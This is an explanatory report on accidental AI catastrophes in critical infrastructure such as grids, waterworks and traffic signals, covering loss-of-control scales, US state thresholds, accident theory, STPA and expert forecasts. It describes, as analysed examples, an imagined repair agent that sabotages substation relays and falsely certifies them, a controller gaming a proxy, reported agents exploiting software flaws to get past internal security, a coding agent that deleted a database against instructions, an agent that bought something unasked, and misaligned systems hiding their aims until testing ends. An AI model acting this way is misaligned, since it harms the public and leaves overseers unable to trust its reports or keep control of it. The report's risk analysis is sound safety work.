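# Accidental AI catastrophes short of extinction, including damage to infrastructure that AI maintains

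## What counts as an accidental AI catastrophe short of extinction

An accidental AI catastrophe short of extinction is an event in which an AI system causes large-scale harm that no human intended and from which society can recover. The subject matters most for critical infrastructure, the services whose failure endangers life or the economy. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how AI affects their security, lists energy, water, transport, communications, healthcare and finance as typical sectors. It describes these services as heavily interdependent and full of old equipment, with little tolerance for failure, and reports that their operators are adopting general-purpose AI at a growing rate.

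Two imagined cases help show what counts as an accidental catastrophe. In the first, a city puts an AI system in charge of its traffic signals and trains it to reduce the average delay per car. Each change of lights adds a few seconds of delay because the yellow has to last long enough for drivers to stop. The system finds that shorter yellows reduce delay, so it keeps shortening them, as far as the roadside hardware allows, until cars that can't stop in time enter the intersection when cross traffic already has a green light. In the second, a power company uses an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions through software tools or equipment) to repair and certify the protective gear in its substations. The agent has developed a goal that nobody gave it, and a weaker grid would help it achieve that goal. So it leaves some of the gear wrongly set and certifies the work as sound. Months later,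 a storm brings down a line, and the gear fails to isolate the fault.

Nobody in the city wanted a crash and nobody at the power company wanted a blackout, so both were accidents. "Accident" here refers to what humans intended, so the word can apply even when an AI system acts on purpose. The repair agent did act on purpose, at least in the sense that the damage served an end it was pursuing and the false certificate helped to hide the damage. The damage was still an accident, just as a dog biting the postman is an accident for its owner even though the dog meant to bite.

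It is practical to group an AI agent's mistakes with its deliberate scheming. In either case, a wrongly set relay looks the same to the engineer who finds it, and the resulting power outage does the same harm to the people affected.

### Three routes to harm

The simplest route is malfunction, a harmful error that serves none of the system's goals. If the traffic controller had misread its units and set a yellow light of 0.3 seconds instead of 3, that would have been a malfunction, because nothing in its training would have rewarded the result. Real malfunctions in language models can be stranger, and impossible to predict from the outside. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, give the example of OpenAI's early models GPT-2 and GPT-3. When asked what one odd string of letters referred to, the model explained the word "distribute", apparently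 because the string was so rare that the model had never learned to use it.

The traffic controller as first described, by contrast, worked well. Its trainers gave it a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. Delay per car is a decent proxy for good traffic management until the easiest way to reduce it is dangerous. A related failure arises even when the objective looks right throughout training. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) calls this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues an unintended aim that gives good results in training and bad ones in an unfamiliar situation.

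Sabotage here means an AI system deliberately damaging or weakening what it was asked to run, repair or build. It requires a misaligned system, one pursuing a goal that its developers and users did not intend, and usually involves some concealment. Stix and colleagues distinguish only between "pure malfunction" and misalignment, which puts badly specified goals in the same category as sabotage. For infrastructure, it is useful to separate the two because they differ in how easily they can be detected. If a traffic-signal controller shortens yellow lights because it has a bad proxy objective, anyone who reads its logs can see this, whereas a saboteur has a reason to behave well while an inspector is watching.

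The borders between malfunction, pursuit of a bad proxy, and sabotage are not sharp. An AI traffic controller that learned to suppress collision reports because each one lowered its score would be pursuing a bad proxy, but its behavior would be close to sabotage. Real incidents are also hard to classify. In 2026, AI agents caused security incidents at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by exploiting unknown software flaws to get past internal security and finish their work. Hochstein (2026) writes in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* that this was less a mistake than a pursuit of goals by means no human colleague would have thought reasonable. These incidents fit the proxy category best, because the agents were hardly malfunctioning and were not trying to damage something in their care.

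Human misuse does not count as an accident. If someone orders an AI system to black out a city, or plants false instructions in the manuals it reads to make it do so, the event is an attack because a human intended the harm. California's legislature drew the same distinction when it named "malicious uses and malfunctions" as two sources of catastrophic risk from AI. Harm from negligence still counts as accidental, however culpable the negligence, because a manager who skips tests to meet a deadline does not intend the resulting crash.

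### How large, and how hard to stop

The category "large but survivable" needs clear boundaries, which Apollo has tried to set for loss of control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define loss of control as a hypothetical state in which a system has strayed so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted results. Stix and colleagues found that published definitions disagree, mainly on whether control must be impossible to recover before it counts as lost, and they proposed three degrees of loss of control instead of one threshold.

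- **Deviation** covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are fairly easy to contain. Their examples are a coding system that wiped an entire production database after its user had told it to change nothing, and OpenAI's web agent Operator, which bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.
- **Bounded loss of control** covers great damage or suffering that is hard to contain, though people can contain it at a price. In one scenario that Stix and colleagues cite, an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems. Hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and people do eventually pull the machines offline, but recovery drags.
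- **Strict loss of control** means harm that is total and permanent, notably human extinction.

These catastrophes mostly belong to the middle degree, though the fit is imperfect because a malfunction can kill a great many people and still end as soon as someone shuts the system off.

The three degrees are based on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how difficult it is to stop the AI system from doing further harm and to halt the process it has already set going. It does not include the difficulty of cleaning up afterwards. Stix and colleagues compare it to catching dominoes in mid-fall, not standing them up again. The two imagined cases differ in persistence. The crashes end once the traffic controller is switched off and the signals return to their old timings, but switching off the repair agent leaves every bad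 relay in place, in substations that nobody has a list of.

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. They kept passages that gave a detailed story or argument about how an AI system could cause an outcome and that met at least one of four official definitions of loss of control. That left 40 scenarios. Only 12 were concrete enough for someone to put a price on them, using an existing estimate or their own rough calculation. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, two are engineered pandemics, and two involve the disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four involve war, economic disruption, a cyber incident and the manipulation of people.

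Two scenarios with cost estimates provide little basis for conclusions about infrastructure. Writers may raise the subject more often than this number suggests, because Stix and colleagues dropped scenarios whose cost was too uncertain to estimate meaningfully, whereas they concede that the cost of extinction is easy to estimate. The number also doesn't indicate how likely such scenarios are, which they did not try to estimate.

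For the line between deviation and bounded loss of control they borrowed a figure from the Strategic National Risk Assessment, which the US Department of Homeland Security led in 2011 to identify the gravest threats to the country. By their account, that assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion. Adjusted for inflation, this is about $1.4 billion. They placed every scenario on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100:

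score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The divisor makes $550 trillion, the figure Stix and colleagues use for extinction, equal to 100. The $1.4 billion threshold scores 62, and the least costly of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, scores 71. The review found nothing concrete in the twentyfold range between those two amounts, though a regional blackout or a series of botched repairs could easily fall there. As of 2025, Stix and colleagues judged that no real-world AI event had reached even the $1.4 billion threshold.

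The same 2011 assessment set a much lower threshold, $100 million in direct losses, for earthquakes, floods, hurricanes, wildfires and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. Stix and colleagues used the highest of the economic thresholds. None of their 12 scenarios would change category under the lower threshold, but a real accident might. A signal or substation failure that cost $500 million would be only a deviation on Apollo's scale, while a flood that cost the same would have counted as a national event in the 2011 assessment.

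Stix and colleagues also use money to measure both severity and persistence. They argue that cost tracks severity because wars, pandemics and hurricanes cost more when they hurt more people, and that it tracks persistence because long blackouts, heatwaves and recessions cost more than short ones. This is reasonable on average. But they had no separate figures for persistence, so they entered the same estimate on both axes, and every scenario falls on the diagonal. The graph therefore cannot show an event that is deadly but brief, like the traffic crashes, or one that has cost little so far but is very hard to undo, like the bad relays. Money also gives more weight to an hour without power in a rich city than in a poor one. Stix and colleagues call the proxy imperfect, suggest measures of health or wellbeing as alternatives, and list scenarios in which severity and persistence diverge as future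 work.

### The thresholds in law

Two American states have each written a damage threshold into law. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

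To meet the definition, an incident must satisfy the numerical criteria and also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

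Of the two imagined cases, the definition plausibly covers only the repair agent, which deceived the company that used it and so could count as evading its user's control. A specialised traffic controller is not a frontier model, so the law would not apply to it however many people died. Even if a frontier model ran the signals and sixty people were killed, the case would involve no weapon, cyberattack or evasion of control, and the deaths would be hard to classify as murder. The definition therefore covers sabotage better than malfunction, although the legislature's own findings name malfunctions as a source of catastrophic risk.

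A second provision requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include any loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, even if it harms fewer than fifty people. However, the statute's definitions do not include "loss of control", and experts disagree about the term. The billion-dollar threshold is also narrower than Apollo's measure, because it counts only property losses, tangible or intangible, while Apollo counts all economic loss. Much of the cost of a blackout comes from work that did not get done, which is arguably not a property loss.

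New York's RAISE Act now has the same threshold as California's law. Older summaries, such as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), give a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion, which was correct for the version New York first enacted. A bill printed in January 2026 repealed and replaced that text (New York State Senate, 2026). The current threshold, in New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), is more than fifty people or more than $1 billion, with the same three kinds of conduct, effective from 1 January 2027. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident and New York gives them 72 hours, but both require disclosure within 24 hours when someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

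### How close AI sits to the controls

Whether an AI system's error causes an accident depends a good deal on how directly the system controls equipment. At the first of three levels, the system advises a human operator, who decides what to do. At the second, it sets targets, such as a temperature or a timing plan, and conventional controllers carry them out. At the third, it controls the equipment itself.

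Google's data centres have gone through the first two stages. In 2016 Google began using a machine-learning system that recommended settings for the cooling plant, which staff then put into effect. In 2018 the company announced that the system was sending settings directly to the plant, where local controllers checked each instruction against their own limits before carrying it out. Staff now supervised the system instead of approving each change, and the local controllers did some of the checking that staff had done before.

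Thapa and colleagues give reasons to doubt that an AI is safe if it only gives advice. In their hypothetical example, an electricity grid operator uses an AI assistant to sort incidents and plan maintenance. Drawing on manuals, incident tickets and notes on the grid's layout, the assistant recommends a switching action that is plausible but unsafe. The person on shift is tired, short of time and working with incomplete information, and accepts the advice because it seems to follow procedure. Neighbouring parts of the grid come under strain, and other tools reuse the same wrong information. In this example an attacker has tampered with one of the assistant's sources, which makes it a case of misuse, but an out-of-date manual could start the same chain of events by accident.

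The documented example at the third level is the coding system that wiped the database. Its permissions (the actions an AI system is authorised to take with its tools) allowed it to delete live data, and the only safeguard was an instruction in words. Stix and colleagues have this sort of arrangement in mind when they advise granting only the permissions a task requires.

Some engineers want to go further. Boris Tane, who has founded a company on the idea, proposes making AI agents the first responders when computing services fail, with a human called in only if the agent is stuck. Tane doubts that most teams will do this. Hochstein expects that some will and that it will often work, but he worries about faults that are too hard for the agents and that they try to repair anyway. Each attempt would make the outage worse, and the people who finally arrive would have to understand both the original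 fault and everything the agents had done to it, possibly while the agents were still trying to help.

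## What accident theory, alignment arguments and forecasters predict

People were making breakdowns worse by trying to fix them long before AI agents existed. On 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, stopped. Emergency pumps started, but their water couldn't reach the generators because maintenance workers had left two valves shut. A relief valve on the reactor then opened, as it should have, but stuck open. A light in the control room made the valve appear closed, though it showed only that the command to close had been sent. The operators concluded that the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

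The sociologist Charles Perrow built a general theory around this accident in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that some accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, as he defined it, the parts affect one another in ways that the designers never planned and the operators can't readily see, so small faults will sooner or later combine in a way that nobody foresaw. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly on the last, in a fixed order, with few spares or alternative routes, so trouble spreads before anyone has worked out what is happening. Perrow called the resulting accidents normal because they come from the structure of the system, even if they seldom happen.

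Under this theory, adding safety equipment doesn't reliably prevent accidents, because each new device can interact with the other parts. At Three Mile Island, the shut valves and the stuck valve all belonged to safety equipment. Perrow didn't expect better management to solve the problem either. He thought no organisation could do well at both giving people on the spot the freedom to improvise, which complexity requires, and having staff carry out drilled responses at once, which tight coupling requires.

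An AI controller could make a service both more complex and more tightly coupled. Nobody can inspect a neural network rule by rule to find out how it will respond to unusual readings, and it can issue commands faster than staff can check them. It may also remove spare capacity, since a system rewarded for cutting costs has a reason to retire a standby pump that sits idle all winter. Perrow classed dams and power grids as tightly coupled but not especially complex, so his theory doesn't imply that accidents are inevitable at every waterworks or substation. The risk depends largely on which jobs the AI connects. If one model trades power, schedules repairs and resets relays, a fault in one of these jobs could spread to the others more easily than when they were run separately.

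A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, thought Perrow was too pessimistic. In the 1980s they studied organisations that, by his account, should have had frequent serious accidents but didn't: US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and an electricity company with a nuclear plant. They called these high-reliability organisations. On a carrier, even a junior sailor can stop a landing, and in an emergency authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem, then returns to the senior officers. Perrow had ruled out this combination of local and central authority. The crews also drill constantly and reward people for admitting mistakes. When a sailor on the *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on the flight deck, officers sent all airborne aircraft to bases on land until someone found it, and they commended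 him the next day.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two schools using the history of US nuclear weapons. The organisations in charge of the weapons had never had an accidental nuclear explosion and looked highly reliable from outside. Sagan found a long series of near misses, including some that safety devices had helped to cause, and concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow.

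The Berkeley findings also depend on people who know their equipment from years of handling it. An AI system that does the routine work takes away that practice, and an update can change its behaviour overnight, so habits that staff learned from last year's version may mislead them. Unlike a flight deck, software can log every command, which preserves near misses that a tired crew would never have written down. Neither school offers a way to calculate how often a disaster will occur.

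### Safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks both schools confuse safety with reliability. A system can be unsafe even when every part works. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which was lost in 1999 although its sensors and software worked as specified. The jolt of the legs unfolding during the descent probably made their sensors send a brief signal, which the software registered as touchdown. It then shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground.

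Her accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. A controller, human or machine, sends commands to a process, receives feedback from it, and acts on its own estimate of the process's state. An accident happens when the commands fail to keep the process within safe limits, even if nothing has broken. Engineers use STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to apply the model before an accident happens. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, recommend STPA for AI because older methods work best when someone can trace a failure to a broken component in a system that doesn't learn or change. They point out that an AI system may behave exactly as it learned to in training and still create a hazard.

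A waterworks might have three pumps and need two of them on an ordinary day and all three on a very hot evening. An AI scheduler decides when to take each pump out of service for maintenance and when to return it, and a crew does the work. The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, such as people falling ill from contaminated water or a fire crew finding the hydrants dry. They then name the hazard that leads to those losses, which is pressure in the mains dropping too low. Low pressure also lets dirty groundwater seep in through leaks. Next they draw the control structure. The duty engineer supervises the scheduler, the scheduler directs the crew, and the crew works on the pumps. Vibration readings, running hours and job reports pass back up the structure.

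The third step is to look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that create the hazard by being wrong, missing, mistimed or applied for the wrong duration.

| Type | What the scheduler does | How the pressure drops |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Orders pump 2 out of service while pump 1 is still in pieces | One pump has to do the work of two |
| Missing | Never orders a service for pump 3, which runs only on hot evenings and so has few running hours | Pump 3 seizes on the first hot evening of the year |
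| Mistimed | Starts a routine service of pump 1 at five in the afternoon during a heatwave, instead of that night | Two pumps face a load that needs three |
| Wrong duration | Ends a six-hour job after two hours, before the crew has refilled the bearing oil | The pump goes back on duty and burns out the same evening |

The last step is to ask why the scheduler might issue each command. Barrett and colleagues supply prompts for every part of the loop, including the controller's decision method, its model of the process, the sensors, the actuators and the delays between them. For the first row of the table, someone may have closed the job report on pump 1 at the end of a shift, so the scheduler's records wrongly show a working pump. Or its trainers may have scored it on crew travel, a proxy objective that favours servicing two pumps in one visit. A saboteur could issue the same order to make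 the pressure drop. The safety rule from this row, never to have two pumps out at once, covers all of these cases, so the engineers don't need to know which one they face.

STPA lists dangers without giving their probabilities, and the list depends on how well the analysts have diagrammed the system. Barrett and colleagues applied their framework to a single simple control loop in normal operation. They left out groups of AI agents and systems that modify themselves, did not try to address alignment, and called it an open question whether the method would work for artificial general intelligence. These limits matter for sabotage because a scheduler that can also order spare parts or message the crew can lower the pressure in a way the table doesn't list, and it is more likely to find such a way by looking for one than by accident.

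### When many sites run the same model

A waterworks that fails alone can borrow tankers and crews from its neighbours. If they all run the same AI model, any flaw in it is present at every site, so they may all fail at once and have nobody to borrow from. Engineers call this common-mode failure: several systems fail together because they share a component or a weakness. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists shared models among the reasons why failures at different institutions may become correlated.

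As a hypothetical example, suppose ten waterworks share an AI model and each loses pressure on one day in a thousand. If the failures are independent, three or more of the ten will fail on the same day about once in 23,000 years. Suppose instead that a tenth of the failures come from a flaw in the shared model, such as a bad update, that affects all ten at once. Each waterworks still fails on one day in a thousand, but all ten fail together about once in 27 years. An operator can't judge the regional danger from its own record, because that record is the same in both cases.

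For the same reason, a second copy of the model is poor at checking the first. One benefit of sharing a model is that a single correction can reach every site, but a bad correction will spread just as fast.

Agents can also fail together without sharing a flaw. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) explores what could go wrong when many AI agents trade and manage power in a smart grid. One pattern it describes is herding. If thousands of household agents all charge their batteries when the price drops, they create a surge that none of them could cause alone. This is close to Perrow's normal accident, with the interactions occurring between software agents. The paper's scenarios identify possible failures but don't show how likely they are.

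### Would a misaligned system give any warning?

Copies of a misaligned model could share a goal as well as a flaw, and much would then depend on whether that goal became apparent early. Some people in AI safety hope for a warning shot, a harmful but survivable AI failure that could lead people to act against worse ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that a clear one will come, for reasons they give in *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

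Their argument is that a system capable enough to defeat humanity would know that people would shut it down if they discovered its aims, so it would have a strong reason to behave well until they no longer could. Weaker systems do misbehave, but in small ways that are easy to explain away. Yudkowsky and Soares add that danger doesn't grow in proportion to capability, so a system a tenth of the way to superintelligence won't do a tenth of the damage. That leaves only a narrow range of capability in which a system would attempt something frightening and fail.

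Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI may cause disasters before then. They expect any clear disaster to come from a much less capable system, and they fear that people will learn the wrong lesson from it, perhaps that a smarter model would have avoided the mistake. They contrast this with the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, after which NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaky coolant line and redesigned the craft. AI developers can't trace a fault inside a model like this, so they retrain the model until the bad behaviour becomes rare. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite COVID-19. Experts could not rule out a laboratory leak as the cause of the pandemic, yet research that makes viruses more dangerous was largely continuing as of August 2025.

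The opposite view is that many misaligned systems will fail visibly first, because they will be flawed, impatient or inconsistent. A flawed system might understand power grids well but its own situation poorly, and so black out the data centre it runs on. An impatient one might care only about what happens this week.

Even a patient system might have good reason to hurry. Suppose it has a 1% chance of getting what it wants if it acts now, and a 60% chance if it waits two years without being replaced. If there is a 99% chance that its developers will replace it before then with a model that doesn't share its goal, waiting gives it only a 0.6% chance of success, so it does better to act now. Many goals also don't require a takeover. An agent can get what it wants on a small scale by embezzling money or falsifying an inspection, and it can be caught doing so.

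A counterargument is that developers will find the systems that misbehave clumsily or too early and train the visible misbehaviour out of them, leaving the systems that hide their misbehaviour well. There would then be a run of failures followed by a quiet period, which people could easily mistake for success.

The two sides differ most over coherence. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on a system that keeps one goal across many sessions and copies without ever revealing it. If the system's conduct varies from one attempt to the next, some attempt will probably expose it. Researchers have begun to measure this inconsistency in language models, calling it error-incoherence. The other side's argument depends on such defects lasting until systems are strong enough to do serious harm. If systems become coherent before then, the early failures may never happen, or may be too small for anyone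 to care about.

An AI system that maintains infrastructure can hide its aims and still cause a survivable disaster. The imagined repair agent secretly left substation equipment wrongly set, and when the storm came, the blackout would have looked like the result of bad workmanship. A city could therefore mistake a catastrophe caused by a misaligned system for a malfunction and miss the warning.

Yudkowsky and Soares described the world's response to the early signs as a collective shrug, partly because those signs came from contrived laboratory tests. Since then, the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 has affected a real company and, as Axios reported in *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), fed a public debate about what can go wrong. A month before the breach, the US government issued an export-control order barring foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's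 models. Export controls are an unusual way to prevent accidents, but the order shows that a government can restrict a model without waiting for a catastrophe.

### Are ordinary safety practices enough?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to deal with AI accidents much as they deal with accidents in other technologies. They argue that the companies that build and deploy a system should carry the main responsibility, that the market will often punish careless companies, and that regulators should fill the gaps. Among self-driving car companies, for example, Waymo was cautious and leads the field, while Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind. The sudden stock market crash of May 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, led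 to new rules that halt trading when prices move too far.

They also argue that dangerous jobs go only to systems that have proved reliable in safer ones. For example, a robot that stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them quickly would be redesigned long before anyone let it run something important. They regard deception as an engineering problem in which defenders have the advantage, because defenders can examine the inside of the system and use other AI to help. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements ruled out a collision.

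This argument is persuasive for faults that show up in ordinary use. It assumes that a system that behaves well in minor jobs will also behave well in major ones, which may not hold if the system can tell when it is being tested. The assumption can also fail for a system that behaves the same way in tests and in use, if it faces its first severe storm only after it is running the whole grid. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a sepsis detector, made by the health software company Epic, that did well in internal tests and then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs during testing had been whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. They offer the example as a reason why adoption in dangerous work is slow, but the flawed tool still reached patients.

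Narayanan and Kapoor's market argument depends on people knowing whose product failed. They acknowledge this when they explain why competition has made transport safer but not social media, where it is hard to prove what caused the harm. A crash under a green light is like the transport case, but a pump that burns out eight months after a bad service is more like social media, because by then the cause may be hard to prove.

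They list further exceptions. Competition over AI might be fiercer than in past industries, and a company might be so large that its failure causes widespread damage, for example if its AI agent runs on nearly every consumer device and misbehaves, destroying data everywhere. They recommend keeping systems decentralised to guard against this kind of common-mode failure. They also predicted in 2025 that AI would spread slowly through dangerous work. The 2026 infrastructure survey by Thapa and colleagues found operators adopting general-purpose AI at a growing rate, which gives some reason to doubt that prediction but doesn't refute it.

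Stix and colleagues, at Apollo Research, accept much less of this. They think commercial and strategic pressure will keep adding to what AI systems may do, until society reaches what they call a state of vulnerability, in which a system has enough access, permissions and ability to cause bounded or strict loss of control as soon as something sets it off. Either misalignment or pure malfunction could do so. Even if researchers solved alignment completely, occasional malfunctions would still occur, because nobody can rule out a fault that nobody has yet seen. Stix and colleagues conclude that most paths from this state eventually lead to loss of control, unless people hold it off indefinitely with safeguards and monitoring.

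Whether an accident "eventually" happens depends on how the risk changes over time. A constant 1% chance each year adds up to about 40% over fifty years and approaches certainty after that. But if the risk starts at 1% and experience halves it each year, the total never reaches 2%. Aviation became safer in roughly this way because investigators learned from each crash. Stix and colleagues partly answer this point by noting that the risk starts afresh whenever a system gains new abilities or permissions, which happens often with AI.

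There is a larger gap between malfunction and loss of control. Stix and colleagues define the state of vulnerability as one in which a trigger is enough to cause loss of control, so their argument relies heavily on that definition. A malfunctioning system has no reason to resist being turned off. The harm would be hard to stop only if the damage spread through the grid or the water network by itself, or if the service depended so heavily on the AI that switching it off made matters worse. Both can happen, but they depend on how engineers built the service, not on how coherent the AI is.

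### What forecasters expect

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament for 169 people. Some were experts in particular risks and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. According to Economist figures quoted in Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, the median superforecaster gave a 2.1% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38% chance that it would cause extinction. The AI experts gave 12% and 3%.

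Both groups therefore thought a catastrophe short of extinction was several times more likely than extinction. But "catastrophe" here means about 800 million deaths, thousands of times worse than most accidents an AI-run utility could cause, so the tournament provides almost no information about those accidents.

The institute later checked the 38 tournament questions that had an answer by mid-2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The experts had given probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the scores that language models went on to achieve on three standard tests, and the superforecasters had given 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting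 tournament?*. These errors are a reason to trust the superforecasters' low risk estimates a little less, though someone can misjudge the pace of AI and still be right about its danger.

The long-range figures are almost impossible to check. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* illustrates this with forecasts of 3% and 0.4% for human extinction by 2100. The first forecast gives survival a probability of 97% and the second gives it 99.6%, so survival would favour the second by a factor of only 1.03. Discussion doesn't necessarily close the gap between such views. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

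The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) is more useful for smaller disasters. It reports a survey of experts, superforecasters and the general public from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Respondents estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Assuming such an event occurs, experts and superforecasters both put the chance that it happens by 2031 at one in four. For the experts, this implies a roughly 15% chance of such an event by 2031.

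The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon. The 62% therefore includes a good deal of misuse, and the published summary doesn't break the figure down by cause. The threshold's two criteria also differ greatly in severity. A badly timed signal could cause a bus crash that kills fifty people, while $100 billion is about seventy times the level at which Apollo's scale begins to count an event as bounded loss of control.

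In the same survey, the median expert gives a 2% chance that AI causes a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity by 2100 if AI progresses slowly, and a 10% chance if it progresses rapidly. These figures don't show whether opinion has changed since the 2022 tournament, which produced similar figures but didn't ask people to assume a pace of progress. The 2026 summary reports no separate figure for extinction. Some of the forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity could happen, a hope that Yudkowsky and Soares reject.

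*Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a post from around early 2025, collected forecasts about AI malfunctions from forecasting platforms. On Metaculus, a site that pools its users' predictions, the forecast was an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032, and a 25% chance of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. An event counts only if the AI behaves unexpectedly, and it doesn't count if it happened because humans ordered it or neglected to monitor the system. Investigators of real accidents nearly always find some neglect, so 80% seems very high under that rule, and some forecasters may not have read the conditions closely.

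Manifold, where people bet play money, has a similar market called *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 lost lives?* It counts each death as a $10 million loss and requires the AI's own decisions or output to cause the event directly. It excludes ordinary software bugs and simple narrow-purpose models, so a plain traffic-signal controller that killed two hundred people might not count, although a general-purpose model that did so would. Markets with few traders can also produce inconsistent probabilities. The same post found a 55% chance on Manifold that AI would kill at least 1,000 people before 2029 and a 56% chance that it would kill at least 10,000.

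The most pessimistic recent survey comes from MIT and the University of Queensland. Axios reports that 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, defined as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to civilisation. The experts answered anonymously over three rounds in late 2025 and could revise their answers after reading one another's reasons, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The total risk depends on how much the 18 risks overlap. If they were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If they were mostly different labels for the same few events, it could be close to 10%. The University of Queensland (2026) lists cyberattacks, weapons development, competitive pressure and failures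 of governance as priorities, none of which is plainly an accident.

The prediction closest to the subject comes from Gartner, a firm that sells research and advice to businesses. In February 2026 it predicted that misconfigured AI "will shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country" by 2028. Gartner's *Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country* (2026) attributes this to ordinary mistakes, such as "a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal". In its power grid example, a misconfigured model classifies normal demand as instability and cuts off whole regions unnecessarily.

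The announcement gives no probability, method or sample. It also doesn't define a shutdown, which could mean a city losing power for an hour or a country losing it for a week. It is therefore weak evidence as a forecast. But engineers can test the mechanism by feeding a model ordinary demand in a simulator, changing one setting, and seeing whether the model cuts off the power.

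## Engineering analysis and simulation of traffic signals

Traffic signals are a good system for testing predictions of this kind because governments publish the rules for the equipment, the physics of braking is simple, and researchers have spent about two decades training AI to run signals in simulators. We can therefore ask how short real hardware would let the imagined controller make its yellow lights, how shorter yellows would affect drivers, and whether anyone gives AI that much control.

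### Inside the cabinet

At a typical American intersection, the electronics sit in a metal cabinet beside the road. The controller, a small computer, sets which lights show and for how long. It gives one set of traffic movements a green, then a yellow, then usually a second or two of red in every direction (the all-red, or red clearance, interval) before the next green. Detectors, such as wire loops under the road or cameras on poles, register waiting cars. A communications link connects the cabinet to a central system, where city staff can change the timing plan and read fault reports.

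The cabinet also holds a conflict monitor, which measures the voltage on the wires to the lamps and checks for forbidden states. When it finds one, it disconnects the lamps from the controller and connects them to a flasher, so that drivers see flashing red and treat the intersection as an all-way stop. The monitor is therefore an interlock, a separate device that blocks a dangerous state whatever the main controller commands. *Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals*, which sets out national rules, requires every signal to have an independent flasher and a monitor circuit that can start it. The Texas transport department's *Flashing Operation* specifies flashing red on all approaches after a malfunction.

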